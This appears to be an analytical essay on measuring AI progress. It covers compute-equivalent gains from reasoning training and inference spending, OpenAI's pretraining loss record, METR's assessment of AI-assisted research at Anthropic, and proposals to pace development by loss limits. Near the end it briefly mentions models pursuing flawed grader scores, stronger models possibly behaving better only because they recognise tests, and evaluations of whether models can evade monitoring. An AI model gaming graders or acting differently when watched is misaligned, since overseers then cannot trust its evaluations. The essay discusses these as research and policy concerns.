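The Llama exchange rate gives a rough estimate of the gain. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart on the original scale. Dividing that gap by the exchange rate of 0.168 gives 3.3, so GPT-4.5's methods would have needed e^3.3, or about 28 times, as much training compute to match GPT-5. Using the rate for each Llama generation separately gives multiples from 16 to 106. All of these estimates assume that compute helps OpenAI's largest models as much as it helped Meta's, and that more pretraining could eventually have reached GPT-5's scores.

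The comparison also gives GPT-5 time to reason and GPT-4.5 none. A later pair of models suggests how much this matters. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick answers, scores 143.6. The two may differ in other ways, so reasoning time may not explain the whole 15-point gap. Still, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 6 points higher than GPT-4.5.

### Reasoning training on the same base model

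The effect of reasoning training is easier to isolate when a developer added it to an existing model, because pretraining hardly changed. DeepSeek made R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, Google made Flash Thinking from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o.

| Earlier model | Reasoning model | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1, 142.7 | +13.6 |
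| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | +6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | +1.0 |

If scores rise with training compute at the rate seen in the Llama models, R1's gain is equivalent to about a 5-fold increase in training compute and o1's to about a 30-fold increase. Google's gain is too small to distinguish from zero, since the 90% interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone runs from 124 to 137. Reasoning training evidently didn't improve every developer's models by the same amount. OpenAI may also have made other changes between GPT-4o and o1.

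Epoch AI considers the arrival of reasoning models comparable, on some tests, to the arrival of the Transformer, which the 2024 study of language models estimated was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute. OpenAI's own pretraining records are consistent with this. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the two models are 27 ECI points apart.

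In growth accounting, reasoning training looks like a very large rise in efficiency, but part of the extra capability came from the inference compute that a reasoning model uses every time it answers, rather than from the training.

### Inference compute as an uncounted input

Five of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which spend more compute on each answer. They score between 0.3 and 3 points higher than the ordinary versions, which is enough to change a short trend. The ordinary versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8.7 points apart, a rate of about 12 points a year. If the comparison ends with GPT-5.5 Pro, the rate is about 17 points a year.

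The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the same thing is happening on a larger scale with METR's time horizon. Over the seven years METR's graph covers, models became about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. METR wants to measure the best performance a model can reach, so it allows generous spending on each task. If the cost of reaching the horizon grows faster than the horizon, the trend increasingly shows performance that is possible but that no one would pay for.

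For Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the question is what an agent costs per hour of human work that it replaces. He read the answers off a METR chart of performance against cost. They rise steeply as each model approaches its limit:

| Model | Cost per human hour on cheaper tasks | Cost per human hour near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
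| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on the same chart, and the agents fail half the time on tasks as long as their horizons. Models on the chart with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. The chart has few models, and Ord suspects it overstates the costs of OpenAI's models, perhaps by several times.

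GPT-5's figures allow an estimate of the gain from extra inference spending. A 45-minute task at $13 an hour costs about $10, and a 2-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240. Spending about 25 times as much made the horizon 2.7 times as long, or 1.4 doublings. At 5 ECI points per doubling, that is about 7 points, roughly the gain from a sixfold increase in training compute. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that if a study records only training compute, its estimate of the gain from better methods could include a large gain that came from inference spending.

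Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that rising costs per task are not by themselves a problem, because longer tasks take more work for people as well as for AI. The more useful measure is the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost. Suppose a model completes 1-hour tasks for $10, and its successor completes 4-hour tasks for $40. Spending per task has quadrupled, but both models cost a twelfth as much as an engineer at $120 an hour. If the successor needed $240 instead, it would cost half as much as the engineer, and some of its progress would have come from spending more relative to the human cost, which a developer can do only until the agent costs as much as a person.

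Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, meaning that models completed longer tasks at the same fraction of the human cost. It allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more inference relative to human effort. The argument relies on invented curves rather than measured costs, so it is more useful for telling the two kinds of progress apart than as evidence of which one happened.

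Ord's own figures partly support Redwood Research. At $13 an hour, about a ninth of the human cost, GPT-5 could already do 45-minute tasks. That is 3.5 doublings beyond GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes, while GPT-5's full horizon of 2 hours is 4.9 doublings beyond it. GPT-5 therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement since GPT-4 without the most expensive part of the spending. This share is approximate because the figures come from different editions of METR's results.

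The cost of reaching a given horizon also falls over time. Epoch AI points out that Ord's analysis includes only models that were state of the art at release, so it cannot show how quickly the cost fell afterwards.

Short exam questions may be different. In another essay, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that most recent gains in reasoning came from using much more compute for each answer. The price study by Gundlach and colleagues partly supports this, since it linked higher spending to much of the improvement on science questions but little of the improvement on mathematics.

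In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement in coding to tools outside the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work. Like inference, the labour and compute behind these tools are uncounted inputs.

### Do the gains carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the results. Work in a company is often different because, as Lee points out, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A model could therefore improve quickly on benchmarks and much more slowly at this kind of work.

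Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of what agents can do with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reported, to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict, so the gap was widening.

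The strongest reply is that METR times generally skilled programmers, who may never have seen the project before. People who know a project well can be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from METR's code. A task that METR rates at an hour may therefore take an OpenAI researcher only six minutes. Correcting for this tenfold difference reduces the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. If horizons double every four months or so, the remaining gaps represent a delay of seven to nine months.

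Part of the remaining gap may come from the conversion. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is about 9 hours, more than twice the 4 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test a 9-hour estimate, so Naam's comparison relies partly on extrapolation.

The tenfold correction doesn't resolve Naam's claim about growth, because both horizons would double at the same pace if benchmark time were always ten times real time. But people choose which tasks to give an agent, and as agents improve, researchers may hand over vaguer and harder work that takes the same number of minutes. Success at that length would then rise slowly even if the agents were improving fast. METR's tasks stay the same from one model to the next, so its trend does not have this problem. OpenAI also changed its method between its two reports, and a few months of data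 are a weak basis for estimating a growth rate.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that researchers' choices changed enough to account for the slower growth. Testing it would require giving successive models the same sample of real research tasks. Until someone does, benchmarks are better evidence that models improved than of how much they speed up research, and only that speedup affects how quickly developers find new efficiency gains.

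## Training records from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can measure things that outsiders have to estimate, including their base models' loss and their unreleased models' scores. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Models at both companies improved much faster in 2026 than before, but the two accounts differ on how much AI-assisted research contributed.

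### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22 and written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, which began producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open problems in mathematics. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to raising the probability of every correct token from 37% to 47%.

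Writing for METR two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model, whose loss is lower still.

The first line doesn't show how uneven the earlier years were. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and then hardly changed for two years. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, released in April 2025. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, but GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, was back near GPT-4's level. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or 0.06 a year. The pace since February is nearly three times that average, which is still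 fast but much less striking than a factor of seven.

### From loss to effective compute

The size of a fall in loss does not show how much developers had to improve, because each further fall takes more compute as a model approaches the floor, E. Applying the basic scaling law to an older and a newer model, and dividing one equation by the other, gives:

growth in effective compute = ((older loss − E) / (newer loss − E))^(1/α)

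Take the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, with an illustrative α of 0.15. If E is 0, the ratio of the losses is 1.20, and raising it to the power 1/0.15 gives about 3. If E is 0.5, the gaps above the floor are 0.41 and 0.26, and the same fall implies 21 times as much effective compute. The exponent matters a great deal too:

| Floor on the loss (E) | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
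| 0.5 | 95 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 745 | 82 | 27 |

OpenAI knows more about α than outsiders do, because it can train one recipe at several sizes and fit a curve. But Pachocki says that nobody knows the floor, and estimates of it can depend heavily on which runs are fitted. Magic published the losses of four runs of its own recipe on private code, which were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte (loss per unit of text instead of per token). If each run used ten times the compute of the one before, as their labels suggest, fitting the first three gives a floor of about 0.10, while fitting the last three gives about 0.19.

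The size of the acceleration is less sensitive to these unknowns than the total gain is. At any moment, the scaling law gives:

growth rate of effective compute = (yearly fall in loss) / (α × (loss − E))

Suppose loss was about 0.90 in the slow period and is about 0.80 in the fast one. With E at 0.5 and α at 0.15, effective compute grew 1.4-fold a year in the slow period and has grown at a rate of 32-fold a year since, which is 9.5 times as fast in logarithms. This ratio does not depend on α, and it rises only from 8 to 11 as E goes from 0 to 0.6. So if one scaling law holds throughout, the growth of effective compute sped up by somewhat more than the sevenfold change in the slope of the loss.

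Growth in the slow period was much lower than estimates from released models imply. If training compute had grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year, not 1.4-fold. The gap is partly because loss can stay flat while efficiency rises. A developer that trains a model to a loss of 0.90 with half the compute previously needed has doubled its efficiency without changing the loss. OpenAI also put much of its effort in those years into reasoning training, which base-model loss doesn't measure.

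Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency. Separating the two requires the training compute of each model, which OpenAI did not publish with the losses. If effective compute grew 21-fold and training compute grew 10-fold, efficiency about doubled. If training compute stayed the same, efficiency grew 21-fold.

The companies have both records. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies combine them and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. But some of that gain may exist only at the larger scale. To find out, the company could train a smaller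 model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the two figures to differ little when companies compare models released only months apart, since compute grows little in that time, and asks companies to publish both.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could use all the methods it had developed in the meantime and the chips that had become available since its last successful large run. gw estimates that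 five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. The largest runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for at least one more increase in scale.

The post calls this the "null hypothesis to beat", and the long plateau before 2026 supports it. OpenAI's explanation is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. If that is right, the pace since February is partly a one-off, because a company can use up a backlog only once. It would also be impossible to tell from the loss alone whether the fall came from compute or efficiency, because larger runs and better methods arrived together.

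Of the explanations for the acceleration, AI-assisted research matters most for forecasts. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that AI played a small role in the first part of the acceleration. But Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks a burst of pretraining discoveries like the recent one in mathematics is conceivable as soon as 2027, because people in deep learning have often missed simple ideas for years. He also acknowledges that deep learning depends more than mathematics does on experiments, which need compute.

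The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. A loss of 0.904 with the new tokenizer would then correspond to 0.859 with the old one. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The tokenizer change could not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

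The test sample is also small. This probably matters less than it seems, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all their scores in the same direction. The sample's narrowness is a bigger problem, because if OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, their loss would fall faster on code than on other text.

Magic's results show how much the choice of text can matter. On private code, its scaling curve reached the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48 times less compute and that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 47 times less, so the two models looked about equally inefficient. On mathematical reasoning, the factors were 127 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

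Measurement probably doesn't explain the whole fall. OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and cybersecurity over the same months, and those abilities don't depend on how OpenAI splits its code into tokens. But as Mowshowitz notes, many things improved at once, so the timing alone can't show that lower loss caused the breakthroughs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. The report measures capability with benchmarks instead of loss, using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR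 as finding that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

METR could include unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these included three whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in figures published with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it adds the unreleased models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3, allowing for errors that the statistical interval doesn't cover.

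METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the extra speed belongs to the residual. Compute may still have contributed as much to progress as before.

The residual must then have grown by far more than 1.9 times. Suppose Anthropic's training compute had been growing fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 15-fold. If AECI scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, then for scores to rise at 1.9 times the earlier pace, effective compute would have to grow by 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 34-fold instead of threefold, which is well above most estimates from released models. Better training methods need not explain all of this growth, because the residual also includes the effects of longer reasoning, purchased data and distillation.

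METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without it, so AI would have made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Under Redwood Research's formula, this would require research labour to be a little over three times as fast.

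Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In the interviews, some researchers also named causes other than AI. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI cause that Anthropic blacked out.

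METR had unusually good evidence for its conclusions, but readers can check little of it. Its full report was about 100 pages long, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic had shown METR its measures of algorithmic efficiency and of model strength in pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would allow a much more direct test than benchmark scores do. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and defends the deletions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

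METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the data. The published report gives two reasons why the 1.9 could be too high: the AECI consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second reason resembles the problem with OpenAI's loss curve, where much of the acceleration depends on a weak starting period.

### A jump at Mythos, or a faster trend?

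In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of models larger than its Opus models. If Mythos was a single large step, a straight line fitted to the months around it would look like faster progress even with no change in the underlying pace.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the Mythos results, considers this explanation. Its author speculates, based on Anthropic's total compute, that Mythos used about 10^27 FLOP. That much compute would be roughly on trend for the industry but could be above trend for Anthropic. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. The essay also points out that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would raise their AECI scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones.

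IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. A guess from outside the company puts Mythos at 10^27 FLOP. If both figures are right, Mythos used more than ten times as much compute as most of those models. At the rate estimated from Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, about as much as eight months of progress at the recent industry pace. Extra compute could therefore account for a jump of that size.

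Mowshowitz considers a single jump at Mythos a defensible reading of the public models alone, but the internal models that followed kept improving too fast for it. The forum post by dprkay combines a jump at Mythos with a subsequent trend 1.63 times as steep as the one before, which also fits well. The jump would then explain part of the acceleration that METR found, but more than half of it would remain.

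A compute-driven jump is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that compute growth had not sped up. The same post suggests that Mythos may have been on Anthropic's long-run compute trend, while Opus 4.7, released at about the same time, was well below it. In that case METR's finding could be true even though Mythos beat Opus 4.7 partly because it used more compute. Publishing each model's training compute would settle the question. So would scores from a few more models, since a jump and a steeper trend would produce increasingly different scores over time.

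### Why OpenAI and METR credit automation differently

OpenAI says automation played the smaller part in its acceleration, while METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's. The companies may differ, but both statements could also be true if AI helped them equally, because OpenAI's acceleration was much larger. Its yearly fall in loss rose sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. If automation caused only a fifth of that 0.134 increase, it added 0.027 a year, which is more than the entire earlier pace. Relative to past progress, that would be a larger effect than most of Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration.

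The measures and dates differ as well. METR's figure covers post-training, where agents can write tasks, run experiments and fix code. It compares October 2026 with a period that ended a year earlier. OpenAI's figure covers only pretraining, where runs are large and ideas take months to reach a finished model, so automation should affect it later. Pachocki's comment about the most recent models suggests that this effect has begun.

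### Loss or compute as a basis for limits

Pachocki published the figures partly to support his proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. One such improvement could be a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects new abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though what they will be is unknown. At the pace since February, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

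Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious drawback is that reinforcement learning improves a model without changing the loss of the base model underneath it. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for two groups of models:

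| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That gap is larger than the gain between any two Claude Sonnet models in the table, yet a regulator tracking only loss would have seen almost no change.

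A limit could also change what developers do. Kaplan warns that loss would be easier to manipulate once it became a target. Pachocki himself notes that new methods can blur the line between stages of training, so a developer might move some pretraining work to a later stage. Developers would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a flawed grader can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. Lorica points out that they could also use the wait to find better training methods. Efficiency would then keep growing while the limit was in place, and the first model trained after its removal could be a large improvement over earlier ones.

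Kaplan has some evidence that holding back pretraining could make models behave worse. Anthropic's larger models got lower misalignment scores in its automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But stronger models are also better at recognising tests, which may be the only reason some of them behaved better.

A limit on training compute has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit efficiency. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A limit on loss covers both compute and pretraining efficiency, because a better method only reaches the limit sooner. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

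Compute is much easier to compare between companies than loss, because an operation is roughly the same thing everywhere, while loss depends on the test text and the tokenizer. Microsoft was able to compare losses because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's private test set. It reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other developers could avoid the tokenizer problem by measuring bits per byte, but they would still need to agree on a secret test text that none of them had trained on.

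Sensible limits on loss are hard to choose because the floor, E, is unknown. With α at 0.15, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 1.7 times as much effective compute if E is 0, but 23 times as much if E is 0.6. Limits that look evenly spaced on a chart of loss could therefore be months or years apart, and regulators could not tell which from the loss figures alone.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Benchmarks of finished models would measure the gains from reinforcement learning that loss does not reflect. But a developer can run them only after training the model, whereas it can forecast loss before a large run begins.
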